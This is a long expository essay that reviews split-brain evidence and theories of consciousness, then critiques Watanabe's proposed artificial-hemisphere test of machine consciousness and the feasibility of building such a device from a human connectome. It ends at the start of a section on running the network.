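Cross-cueing might explain correct spoken answers, although control of the same-side arm cannot. In a 1971 experiment, Gazzaniga and Hillyard flashed digits from 2 to 9 in the left visual field of a patient called LB, who named them correctly but took longer for larger numbers. LB said he counted silently until one number "stood out". Volz and colleagues note that Pinto's group did not report reaction times that might have revealed a similar strategy in its speech experiments.

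Pinto, Villa and colleagues replied in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) that patients have no need to develop elaborate cues, since they can move their eyes in daily life. They also estimated that a cue carries about one bit, enough to choose between two options, while most of their tasks needed more. LB's results suggest that this estimate is too low for slow replies. Picking one of eight digits takes three bits (2³ = 8), and a single signal can convey all three if its timing within a count indicates the digit. However, Volz and colleagues do not know whether LB's signal was muscular or passed through the brain, and the method might not work for arbitrary pictures.

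Volz and colleagues also present evidence for two streams. In one experiment, split-brain patients remembered two sequences of patterns at once, one in each hemifield, which healthy people could not do. In another, the patients found a target about twice as fast when the experimenters divided the search display between the hemifields, but this did not speed up healthy people. Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that the right hemisphere could match pictures to words and remember them without being conscious.

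These experiments show independent processing more clearly than independent experience. De Haan and colleagues note that healthy people also track moving objects separately in the two halves of the visual field, yet see all the objects together.

In experiments published in 2023, DDC judged whether two shapes were the same when both were in one hemifield or when there was one on each side. He was at chance when the shapes were on opposite sides, but he was highly confident on 52% of those trials, compared with 21% when the shapes were in one hemifield. He also said the divided version was easier. Pinto and colleagues suggest that he experiences a whole visual field but has lost the automatic process that integrates it, though they acknowledge that he might instead lack insight into a deficit. On either reading, a person can be sure of a judgement about both hemifields when the hemispheres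 are not sharing the information it requires, which complicates any test that relies on what the person says they see.

The 2020 review brought the two sides together, with Pinto, Volz and Hillyard among its twelve authors. They agreed that the evidence could not settle whether a split brain contains one conscious subject or two. In one experiment they proposed, a patient would choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining something, while a scanner reads each hemisphere separately. Two subjects choosing independently and at random would agree on a quarter of trials, and the chance of agreeing ten times in a row would be (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Unrelated choices would be strong evidence for two subjects, but matching choices would be weaker evidence for one, because the hemispheres might share habits or exchange a signal below the cortex.

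### New patients and a centimetre of fibres

Complete callosotomies are now rare, but a group of German patients has recently provided new evidence. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared three adults with complete cuts to a man called BT, whose surgeon had stopped early for technical reasons. About one centimetre of BT's corpus callosum remained at the back, in the splenium. The table gives the number of correct answers on three of the tasks. In each pair of rows, the second requires information to cross between the hemispheres.

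| Task | BT (partial cut) | NR (complete) | TJ (complete) | LJ (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count fingers shown on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| Count fingers shown on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |
| Show where a touch was, same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Show where a touch was, other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
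| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

The patients with complete cuts broadly showed the pattern Sperry and Gazzaniga had described. TJ said she felt nothing when the experimenters put an object in her left hand, although she could locate touches on that hand with its own thumb. Bekir and colleagues conclude that the patients showed no sign of the unified control Pinto's group had reported.

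Some of the scores come from too few trials to support much. The researchers counted NR as unable to name objects in his left hand because 3 out of 5 was not significantly better than guessing, while BT's 4 out of 5 was, so their different results rest on a difference of one object. TJ's score of 4 out of 30 on touch is much more convincing.

Members of the same team have since given some of the patients a computerised version of Pinto's task with eye-tracking. Michael Miller reported in March 2026, at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), that they again found no unified control. At the same session, De Haan maintained that cutting the callosum does not necessarily create two conscious agents. Time since surgery may explain the different results. Bekir and colleagues tested their patients with complete cuts between six months and about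 three years after surgery, whereas Pinto's patients had had many years to learn ways around the cut. The groups also differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible guess.

BT showed no disconnection on any task. The researchers had expected him to integrate what he saw and little else, because textbook anatomy assigns different functions to different parts of the corpus callosum, with vision at the back.

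BT's brain activity matched his behaviour. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together while patients rested in a scanner. *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025) reports that they compared six patients with 100 healthy adults. In the four patients with complete cuts, networks were largely confined to one hemisphere or the other. Networks looked nearly normal in the two with partial cuts, BT with about 10% of the callosum left and the other patient with about 62%.

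All the patients Bekir and colleagues tested still had their connections below the cortex, but only BT was fully integrated, so the remaining callosal fibres probably made the difference. Their effect may have taken time to appear, since researchers tested BT about six years after his operation, and some earlier patients with only the splenium left had shown partial disconnection within months of theirs. Miller told Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, that he suspects the reorganisation happens in the first year. It is also possible that some of the earlier patients had too few fibres left.

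This is the best evidence for the part of the joining claim that concerns the commissures, and it suggests that an interface might not have to replace every fibre. But it is evidence about behaviour and brain activity, so any conclusion about experience is an inference. Synchrony between hemispheres can also arise without communication. Santander and colleagues studied eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain* (2026). They found that watching a film increased synchrony, because both hemispheres received the same input. A shared film cannot explain BT's results, since he was at rest and also passed the behavioural tests.

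### Does unity end suddenly?

Theories of consciousness differ on whether a complete cut produces two streams. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a central hub broadcasts it widely through the brain. Each hemisphere has its own frontal hub, so de Haan and colleagues take the theory to favour two streams. Recurrent processing theory ties experience to feedback within sensory areas. It does not require the contents of one mind to be integrated, so it allows a split brain to have a single stream.

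Integrated information theory makes the most definite prediction. It assigns a system a quantity, Φ, for how much its parts affect one another as a whole, and holds that only a system with a maximum of Φ is conscious. Applied to the hemispheres, this gives one mind as long as

Φ(both together) > Φ(left) and Φ(both together) > Φ(right)

Cutting fibres lowers the value for the two hemispheres together. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who supports the theory, told the 2026 symposium that at some point, cutting a few more axons should turn one mind into two. He thinks the German patients are evidence for this, since BT seems to have one mind and the patients with complete cuts seem to have two.

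The results fit the prediction but do not test it closely, because two patients with partial cuts cannot show whether the change is sudden, and none of the researchers measured Φ. A brain that gradually reorganised around its last remaining fibres could produce the same results.

Koch's account also exposes a gap in Watanabe's reasoning from split-brain patients. If the theory is right, an intact brain contains one mind and the surgery creates a second. In that case, finding two streams after the surgery would not show that there were two before it. De Haan and colleagues mention that some people find two conscious hemispheres in every healthy brain so implausible that they count this as a reason to doubt that split-brain patients have two streams.

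### The master-master assumption and its rivals

The master-master assumption is about intact brains, where nobody can observe each hemisphere's contribution to experience separately. Damage to the visual cortex on one side can leave a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field, but this would also happen if the damaged hemisphere only supplied data to the other.

Watanabe also argues that each hemisphere must contribute some of the experience itself. He said in 2014 that people see both hemifields as one scene even though the hemispheres do not exchange all their visual information. If so, neither hemisphere could produce the whole detailed scene from what it receives. BT's case gives this some support, because he did well with a small fraction of the usual fibres. But the tasks were undemanding. Reporting one of five finger counts takes a little over two bits, far less than a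 detailed picture, so his scores do not show how much of a scene crossed between his hemispheres.

Several rival readings remain, and they would affect the proposal differently.

If Pinto is right that a split brain has one stream of consciousness with divided access to information, the commissures do not make a person a single subject. The joining claim would be false, and Watanabe could not count on surgery to divide one consciousness into two. Connections below the cortex might unify consciousness instead. A machine attached only at the commissures would lack those connections, so it could be conscious without the person ever noticing.

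Philosophers including Michael Lockwood and Elizabeth Schechter have explored partial unity, in which two subjects share some experiences but not others. After a callosotomy, for example, detailed vision might be separate while a mood was shared. Partial unity would be less of a problem for Watanabe's test, which concerns vision, but the commissures alone might not be enough to merge everything else in a mind.

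The philosopher Adrian Downey argues that learned cross-cueing, through the body or the surroundings, can itself unify a patient's visual experience. If so, unity would not require nerve fibres between the hemispheres, and a person who reported a single visual field might have it because of cues rather than the interface.

Integrated information theory's claim that an intact brain has only one stream of consciousness is less of a problem for Watanabe's reasoning than it first appears, because the theory still counts both hemispheres as part of the physical basis of that one experience. A machine that was not part of that basis would contribute no experience of its own, as Watanabe's reasoning requires.

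The most damaging possibility is that one dominant hemisphere generates the experience of both hemifields. Evidence that either hemisphere can be conscious alone does not rule this out, because a hemisphere that only supplies data while connected to the other might generate experience once it is on its own. De Haan and colleagues also consider it unsettled how much consciousness a disconnected right hemisphere can produce. If a living hemisphere could dominate an artificial one in the same way, a person's report of seeing the whole scene would not show that the machine was conscious.

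## The artificial hemisphere test of machine consciousness

Watanabe's published summaries of his test leave several practical details open, but with an artificial right hemisphere it would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers build a candidate law of consciousness into the device and check from outside that it can recognise objects.
2. Surgeons take the living right hemisphere out of service and connect the device to the left one where the commissures used to run.
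3. The device receives the left half of the scene. If this comes from a camera, the camera has to follow the person's gaze, because what counts as left depends on where the eyes point.
4. The person looks at a fixed point while pictures appear on both sides of it.
5. The person judges whether the two halves appear as a single scene.

For most people, the right hemisphere would be the sensible one to replace, because the left usually controls speech and the answer would then come from living tissue. If the machine controlled speech, its answer would be no better evidence of consciousness than a chatbot's.

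In his OIST abstract, Watanabe counts the test as passed if the left and right visual fields appear as a unified whole, but he does not define a failure. Presumably the person would see only the right half of the scene, and the left half would be missing, like the space behind one's head, rather than black.

According to the University of Tokyo's *Research and Development of Machine Consciousness*, an outline of Watanabe's laboratory programme, anyone who experiences the machine's visual field in Watanabe's test must conclude that consciousness "has genuinely emerged" in the machine. Other researchers expect less of such tests. *Test for consciousness beyond consensus cases* defines a test for consciousness as a method that justifies higher confidence that a system is conscious, and treats all such tests as defeasible, meaning further evidence can overturn their results.

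### Behavioural tests and visual prostheses

Watanabe rejects both behavioural tests and inspection of a machine's internal workings. He thinks the only remaining method is for people to connect the machine to their own brains and check for themselves. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) also finds neither approach satisfactory alone, since nobody knows which internal structures are necessary or sufficient for experience, but suggests that a robust test would probably combine the two.

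But seeing by means of a machine does not show that the machine is conscious. In one kind of visual prosthesis, a camera drives electrodes in the visual cortex and the wearer sees spots of light. The camera experiences nothing, and the living brain produces the experience from the camera's data. An artificial hemisphere, though much more elaborate, might also experience nothing and only supply data to the living brain.

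Watanabe's answer is to have his device exchange only the kind of signals that the commissures normally carry, which he thinks contain too little detail to produce a full picture. In the abstract of his 2014 Berkeley talk, he says that this depends on an assumption about the connections between the hemispheres and on "neuronal stimulus-invariance". He does not explain stimulus-invariance there, but it usually means that a neuron responds in much the same way to an object despite changes in, for example, the object's position or size. Such neurons might signal that there is a face on the left without conveying every detail of how it looks.

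His argument then has four steps:

1. The commissures carry less detail about a hemifield than a person experiences there.
2. The living hemisphere learns about the device's hemifield only through the artificial link, which carries no more than the commissures do.
3. The living hemisphere therefore cannot generate a detailed experience of the device's hemifield.
4. If the person has such an experience, the device must be generating it.

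Step 3 is doubtful if Watanabe's later theory, the generative model hypothesis, is correct. Under this hypothesis, experience comes from an internal simulation, which can add detail that the senses do not supply, as it does in dreams. A living hemisphere that received a rough summary of the left side might therefore simulate a rich scene. Watanabe partly anticipates this by requiring the experience to be "authentic" as well as fine-grained, so invented detail would not count. But to check for invented detail, researchers would have to ask the person what is there, and the living hemisphere can answer only from what it has received.

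### Two objects with the same signal

Watanabe recognised in 2014 that his argument has an odd consequence. If the device generates the experience, researchers should be able to find two objects that look different to the person even though the interface carries the same signals for both.

Suppose, for example, that the device's hemifield contains a three-by-three grid of squares and the interface conveys only the number of dark squares. In pattern A the four corner squares are dark, and in pattern B the four squares at the middles of the sides are dark. The living hemisphere receives "four" for both patterns, but the device's internal state differs between them, so its experience may differ too if it is conscious.

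The experimenters ask whether the pattern is A or B. The living hemisphere has to answer, but it has no basis for giving different answers to A and B. If the person still answers correctly, the difference in experience must have reached the living hemisphere by some route other than the signals.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this precise. Let S be the stimulus, C everything that crosses from the device to the living hemisphere, and R the person's report. The mutual information I(S;R), measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing the report reduces uncertainty about the stimulus. If S affects R only through C, and the living hemisphere has no separate knowledge of how the device produced C, then

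I(S;R) ≤ I(S;C)

In other words, nothing that happens after C can restore information about the stimulus that C has lost. With A and B equally likely, there is one bit to learn. The interface carries the same signal for both, so I(S;C) = 0. I(S;R) must then also be 0, and the person will be right only half the time. If the person were right on 90% of trials with each pattern, the report would contain

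1 + 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits

and at least that much would have had to cross the interface. Experimenters who got this result should first look for a leak, such as a small eye movement that brought the grid into the other hemifield.

The inequality limits what the person can report but does not determine what the device experiences. It also allows the person to say "I see the left side in sharp detail", because that sentence contains almost no information about the stimulus. Watanabe therefore faces a dilemma. If the person's reports contain accurate detail, that detail has crossed the interface, and the living hemisphere might have generated the experience from it, as a prosthesis wearer's brain does. If the reports lack such detail, the experimenters have only the person's general impression that it is there.

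Watanabe could reply that, under the master-master assumption, a living hemisphere never generates the experience of the other hemifield, however much information it receives about that hemifield. This reply avoids the first half of the dilemma, but the argument then depends entirely on the assumption, and the limited capacity of the commissures no longer matters.

### The conflict with physics

Watanabe accepted that the two-objects case is "clearly violating the law of physics", but thought something similar probably happens in every intact brain. As one example, he cited people's ability to detect perfect symmetry, which he thought would otherwise require more information than the hemispheres exchange.

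Judging symmetry takes less information than this suggests. Suppose each hemisphere has one half of a pattern of dark and light squares, and both use the same random selection of squares, fixed in advance. Each hemisphere computes whether the number of dark squares in its selection is odd or even, and one sends its result, a single bit, to the other. The results always match if the halves are mirror images and differ half the time if they are not. With ten independent selections, the hemispheres would miss an asymmetry only about once in a thousand times (1/2¹⁰), however large the pattern. Brains presumably use some other method, but the example shows that people can be very good at detecting symmetry without their hemispheres exchanging the whole picture and without breaking any physical law.

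Watanabe explained the supposed violation by appealing to chaos. He concluded that the chaotic fluctuation does not carry information in the normal sense, because decoding it would require infinitely precise knowledge of the brain's starting state.

The demand for infinite precision is too strong. An observer with high but finite precision could follow the activity for a short time, until small errors grew too large. This would be extremely hard in a brain, but not impossible in principle.

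A signal can also carry information that no outside observer is able to decode. Suppose the two hemispheres share a random bit K, which is 0 or 1. The device codes object A as 0 and object B as 1, reverses the code whenever K is 1, and sends the result. Someone who monitors only the interface will see 0 and 1 equally often for both objects and will learn nothing, so I(S;C) = 0. The living hemisphere, which has K, can undo the reversal and identify the object every time. This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because here the living hemisphere does have separate knowledge of how the device produced the signal. The correct limit is

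I(S;R) ≤ I(S;C,K)

and the right-hand side is one bit.

Chaotic systems that influence each other can synchronize, so two connected hemispheres might share something that works like K. Their signals would then look like noise to researchers but still be useful to the brain. This would explain much of what Watanabe says about chaos without any new physics, but it would undermine his argument, since the living hemisphere would be receiving the detail after all. And if the signals for the two objects were physically identical, chaos could not help, because there would be no difference for it to amplify.

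The claim about physics is missing from Watanabe's later summaries. A figure from his 2017 book, which MinD in a Device reproduced in 2019, gives the same criterion for passing the test but omits the claim. The publisher's description of his 2022 book presents the test and the neural algorithm theory as the book's two key suggestions, and one chapter title is a question about whether consciousness is information or an algorithm. The change of emphasis fits his move from chaotic fluctuation to generative models. But short summaries leave a lot out, so the omission is only weak evidence that he has dropped the claim.

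### An unconscious device that sends the same signals

The claim matters because without it the test faces a serious objection:

1. The device affects the living hemisphere only through the signals it sends.
2. An unconscious device could send the same signals as a conscious one.
3. A living hemisphere that starts in the same state and receives the same signals will go through the same later states.
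4. The living hemisphere produces the person's report.
5. The person will therefore give the same report whether or not the device is conscious.

Some philosophers would reject premise 2 because they think anything able to respond like a conscious hemisphere in every situation must itself be conscious. But the objection only requires that something unconscious could produce the same report in a single session. Suppose engineers recorded everything a conscious device sent during one session, then played the recording to the same living hemisphere, reset to its original state. Nobody could reset a brain so exactly, but in principle the recording would produce the same report, and hardly anyone thinks a recording is conscious.

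Premise 3 needs a small adjustment if brain activity is partly random. The living hemisphere might then give different answers on different occasions, but the probability of each answer would be the same with either device.

The 2014 claim about physics would let Watanabe reject premise 1. If physics works as usual, a conscious device and an unconscious one that send the same signals cannot lead to different reports, but they might if the device's experience could influence the living hemisphere without changing the signals.

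The best reply is that if the device is conscious and its experience has merged with the person's, the person sees the left side and does not have to infer anything from a report. Watanabe describes the test as "seeing for ourselves". A dreamer may be as sure of being awake as someone who really is, but the person who is awake can still have good evidence about the room around them. In the same way, a person who is really seeing through the device might know it, even though someone connected to an unconscious device would be just as certain and would be wrong.

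This reply assumes that the two experiences merge into one subject's experience, which the split-brain evidence leaves unsettled. It also assumes that the person's evidence can include something that makes no difference to the living hemisphere. Even if both assumptions are true, the person could not share the evidence, because other researchers would hear only a report that an unconscious device would also have produced. Nor could the person rely on memory after disconnecting the device, because the living hemisphere would have the same memories whether or not the device had been conscious. Watanabe hopes that the test will make consciousness research a proper science of hypotheses and experiments, but if this reply is right, each scientist would need to have the operation and stay connected to have the evidence.

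### Dancing qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagined a similar operation in defence of the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. Functional organisation is the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, and qualia are the qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

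Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of a person's brain, with the same organisation, experiences blue where the person experiences red. A series of brains runs from the person's to the copy in ten equal steps. Red and blue are too different for all ten steps to be unnoticeable, so two neighbouring brains in the series have clearly different experiences, though at most a tenth of their parts differ. Surgeons install the silicon version of that tenth in the first brain as a backup circuit, with a switch that selects either the neurons or the chips.

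Flipping the switch would change the person's experience from red to something else, and flipping it again would change it back. But the two circuits perform exactly the same function, so the person's thoughts would continue as before and the person would notice nothing. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational person paying full attention could miss such a change, so he concludes that the experience does not change and that the principle is probably true.

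Chalmers says that someone could in principle perform this experiment, but that it would be pointless because we already know the person will report no change. The identical-signals objection to Watanabe's test is similar. If the replacement functions the same way, the person will give the same report, whatever happens to their experience.

Watanabe could still use one of Chalmers's premises, that a rational person with an unimpaired mind is not massively mistaken about their own experience. A person connected to an unconscious but otherwise perfect hemisphere would be wrong about half of what they thought they saw. In a companion argument, Chalmers describes a half-silicon man called Joe, who admires the bright red uniforms at a basketball game while experiencing only a tepid pink. Chalmers thinks people like Joe are logically possible, but that we have good reason to believe they don't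 exist. If he is right, passing the test would be strong evidence that the device is conscious.

The philosopher John Searle suggested that a patient in Joe's position might know they were going blind while hearing their own voice calmly name colours. Chalmers replies that the brain has nowhere to hold this new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before. The same reasoning applies to a living hemisphere that receives its usual signals from an unconscious device, so the person would not be secretly aware that half the scene had gone.

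But borrowing Chalmers's premise would make the test less important. He uses it to argue that any device with the right organisation is conscious, and engineers can check a device's organisation from outside. The test would then be a useful check on their work, but no longer the only way to detect consciousness.

His argument also does not apply directly to Watanabe's device, which would have a generic brain's wiring instead of an exact copy of the missing hemisphere's organisation. The principle does not guarantee that a machine can have the right organisation, either. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can be organised in the way consciousness requires.

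### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed performing an experiment of this kind. In her chip test, doctors temporarily suppress a small part of a person's brain and have a silicon chip take over its function. The person then attends to their own experience and reports whether anything is missing. If nothing is, the doctors continue replacing parts in the same way. If the whole brain becomes silicon without the person detecting any loss, Schneider would conclude that the chips support consciousness.

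Schneider would not trust the report of someone whose brain was already entirely silicon, since an unconscious copy might say the same things. She would trust a person's report after one small replacement, because consciousness is unlikely to depend on such a small part. In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) argue that these two positions are hard to hold together. They ask why we should trust the second-to-last report, when nearly all of the brain is already silicon, if we can't trust the last one. They add that a gradual change can make errors easier, because the person may slide into them.

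They also give an example in which a chip replaces only one brain region. Suppose that region normally produces the feeling of thirst, and the chip copies its function. When a part of the brain that handles introspection sends a query to check on the region, the chip returns the signal that the living region would have sent, and the person concludes that they still feel thirsty. The chip does this because the engineers copied the region's function well, not because anyone designed it to deceive.

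The first criticism is weaker against Watanabe's test than against Schneider's, because the hemisphere that makes the judgement stays entirely biological. His test also has an advantage if consciousness is divided between the hemispheres, because the missing experience would be half the visual field, which is harder to overlook than a small part. But the thirst example applies to his test almost unchanged, because the part that introspects in that example is also living tissue, and a good substitute misleads it by sending the usual signals.

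Udell and Schwitzgebel call the general difficulty an "audience problem". People who think that a machine with the right functions is conscious don't need the test, and people who doubt it shouldn't be convinced when a machine passes. Watanabe's test seems to have the same problem. He says we need a subjective test because an unconscious machine could behave just like a conscious one, but if so, an unconscious hemisphere could presumably also send the same signals as a conscious one.

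Some people might still learn something from a pass. Udell and Schwitzgebel think Schneider's test could help researchers who believe consciousness depends on a certain kind of internal organisation and want to know whether a device has it. Watanabe's test could help them in the same way. If a device with the wrong internal dynamics failed to cooperate with living cortex, the failure might reveal a fault the engineers had missed.

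### False passes and false fails

The test could also go wrong if the person fails to notice that part of the scene is missing. People normally don't notice a hole at the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, even with the other eye closed. The living hemisphere might similarly fill in the left side of a plain wall, so that the person reports a unified scene even though the device contributed nothing.

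Brain damage can cause much larger errors. Some people who have become blind insist that they can see. Chalmers sets these cases aside because the patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is not. Watanabe's volunteer would have just lost a hemisphere, or at least the use of it, so researchers could not assume that the volunteer's judgement was unimpaired. The split-brain patient DDC is another reason for caution, because he was often highly confident about comparisons between the hemifields even when he performed no better than chance.

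Accurate answers would not prove experience either. In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, Schubert uses thought experiments about "sensory mimics", people who receive only symbolic information in some sensory modality. If the interface sent the living hemisphere the message "red cup on the left", the person could correctly name the cup without seeing it. An honest person might mention this, so the experimenters should ask what the left side looks like as well as what is there.

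As controls, the experimenters could switch the device off without warning or feed it a picture from a different scene. If the person went on describing a complete and accurate view, something other than the device would be responsible. Another control would be a simple relay that sent the same kind of signals but lacked the candidate mechanism of consciousness. If the person also passed with the relay, either the relay would be conscious or passing would not require consciousness. Watanabe does not mention this control in his summaries, though it is one of the few ways to check the test itself. Failing with the relay would not show that passing requires consciousness, because the relay's signals might just have been worse.

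False fails seem even more likely, at least in early trials. A conscious device could fail the test because the interface reached too few fibres, delivered its signals too late or connected them to the wrong neurons. The living hemisphere might also need months to adapt. Or the device's experience might never merge with the person's, perhaps because merging depends on connections below the cortex that the device lacks.

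Schneider treats her own test the same way. A pass is supposed to be sufficient evidence of consciousness, but a failure may only mean that the engineers made a mistake, and she would blame silicon itself only after many attempts had failed. This is a problem for Watanabe's larger programme, in which researchers need to reject false laws as well as confirm true ones, because they could rule out very little from one failed device. They would learn more if they tested two devices with equally good interfaces and only one passed, but they would still have to show that the difference was in the experience and not just in the signals.

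### The animal version

Watanabe's 2014 plan to test his fluctuation hypothesis on laboratory animals avoids many of these difficulties, because only the link between the two living hemispheres would be artificial. He thought even a limited number of connections might be enough, which would make the experiment far easier to build.

Researchers would train an animal on a matching task, such as pressing a lever only when the shapes on the left and right are the same. They would then cut the connection between its hemispheres and confirm that it can no longer do the task. Next, they would install an artificial link that records the activity in each hemisphere and reproduces it in the other. Finally, they would compare the animal's performance with the full link and with a filtered one that transmits the average activity but not the fluctuations.

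| Full link | Filtered link | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The task depends on something the filter removed. Watanabe would count this as strong support. |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Average activity is enough for this task. This would count against the hypothesis, unless the task was too easy. |
| Fails | Fails | The link is probably inadequate, and the hypothesis remains untested. |
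| Fails | Succeeds | The fluctuation, or the way the link reproduces it, interferes with the task. |

The first result would be less decisive than Watanabe suggests, partly because what counts as "fluctuation" depends on how long a period the researchers average over. If they average over a tenth of a second, the exact timing of each pulse within that period counts as fluctuation, although the timing may carry ordinary information about the shapes. If they average over a second, even a change of shape during that second could count. The filter would also delay the signals, because averaging takes time, and the delay alone might spoil the animal's performance.

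Researchers could separate some of these explanations by adding a recorded fluctuation from an earlier trial to the filtered signal. If this restored the animal's performance, the hemispheres would need some fluctuating background activity, but not the particular fluctuation caused by the current shapes. If only the live fluctuation worked, it would probably be carrying information about those shapes. Researchers could then look for that information with ordinary statistical methods, but failing to find it would not show that it was absent. As in the example of the shared random bit, a signal can look random to anyone who does not know the state of the receiver.

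None of the four results would show directly what the animal experiences. A matching task measures whether the hemispheres can combine information, and they might do that without sharing any experience. The experiment could still discredit the fluctuation hypothesis at a much lower cost than a human trial. The artificial link would also be a first test of whether engineers can replace the connection between two hemispheres.

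## Building the device and connecting it to a brain

The animal experiment would need only an electronic link between two living hemispheres. The human test would also need a machine to replace a hemisphere, and Watanabe wants to base the machine on the wiring of a dead human brain.

### Mapping a dead brain

Technicians first treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope, which can resolve individual synapses, the points where neurons connect. Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the software's mistakes. The finished map is called a connectome. At 30 nanometres per slice, a human hemisphere about 15 centimetres long would make five million slices.

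So far, researchers have mapped whole brains this way only in small animals. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The McGovern Institute says the fly map took hundreds of scientists six years, even with AI tools and a worldwide community of proofreaders. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* presents a newer map that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google helped make it, and Januszewski and Jain presented it to the public in September 2026 in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*.

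Researchers have mapped only samples of mammalian brains. Most of the figures below come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues.

| Tissue | What the map contains | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Female fruit fly brain | 139,255 neurons, about 50 million synapses | All of it |
| Male fruit fly brain and nerve cord | About 166,000 neurons | All of it |
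| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | 0.2% |
| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | About 16,000 cells, only 104 of them fully proofread | 0.00007% |

A human brain has about 1.4 million times the volume of the sample in the last row. Images of the whole brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The best compression methods in the survey would reduce that to about 16 to 22 million terabytes.

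The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first one, of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, so mapping half of it at $100 each would cost about a trillion dollars. Another fall by the same factor would bring that to about $6 billion, which a government could afford. The first fall took about four decades, but the next could be much faster because recent AI methods have cut key tracing errors by a factor of ten or more. Researchers who spoke to the McGovern Institute still expect a mouse connectome to take another 10 to 15 years.

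Zanichelli and colleagues consider mapping a mammal's brain difficult but not fundamentally limited, because imaging dead tissue can take as long as necessary. They are much less optimistic about recording the activity of every neuron in a living mammal's brain.

### From a wiring diagram to a working network

A simple model of a spiking neuron shows what the map would supply and what would still be missing. Each neuron has a voltage V, which it updates at every moment:

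V ← a × V + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here sᵢ is 1 if input neuron i has just fired and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the strength of its connection (negative if the input inhibits), and a is a number below 1 that makes the voltage leak away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to zero. Engineers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire model.

The connectome shows which neurons are connected but gives much less information about how strong the connections are, because electron microscopy captures few of the molecules that set the strength of a synapse or how easily a neuron fires. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue and images it with light, can preserve labels for some of these molecules, but nobody has used it to map a whole mammalian brain at the level of synapses.

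Watanabe would find the missing connection strengths by training the network. The University of Tokyo outline uses the mapped connections as the initial weights. Training on a lifetime of video, or in a virtual body, then adjusts them to reduce the network's errors.

Training a spiking network is awkward because small adjustments often have no visible effect. Suppose a is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and one input of strength 0.4 fires at every step. The voltage goes to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.08, so the neuron fires on the third step. With a strength of 0.39 it also fires on the third step, so the output doesn't show whether the change helped. Engineers usually get round this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope when they calculate the adjustments.

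Some evidence suggests that combining wiring with training can work. The MIT neuroscientist Ila Fiete told the McGovern Institute that early studies have used both to infer what individual neurons do, and University of Tokyo researchers in Watanabe's laboratory have tried the approach on part of the fly's visual system. Fiete said the challenge is to do it for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

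A model can reproduce some behavior from wiring alone. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself. Its body is driven by leaky integrate-and-fire neurons connected according to the female fly map. But as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out, the model has no rule for changing its connections, so it cannot form a memory. Walking and grooming are also largely inborn in flies, whereas much of what a human hemisphere does depends on learning.

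Results for the worm *C. elegans* are less encouraging. Zanichelli and colleagues report models that reproduce some of its behaviours. But Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that scientists have known the worm's full wiring for years and still cannot emulate its brain activity. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings from the whole animal to the wiring data. Watanabe would rely on training to make up for most of this missing information, but nobody has shown that training can do so even for a worm.

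The amount of training data is also a problem. Eighty years of waking life at 16 hours a day is about 1.7 billion seconds. If one hemisphere has half of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, each second of video would have to determine the strengths of about 30,000 of them. This is not impossible, since children's brains develop with no more experience than this, but many different sets of strengths would probably fit the video equally well. A network trained from scratch could therefore end up working in a completely different way from a human brain, which is a good reason to start from human wiring. In 2019 MinD in a Device planned to build a generative model first and turn it into a spiking network afterwards, which would have lost that advantage.

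Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A conventional upload would have to emulate one particular brain, including whatever makes that person's memories theirs. Watanabe needs a network that works like a human brain in general, so he does not have to recover a dead person's exact connection strengths.

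### Running the network

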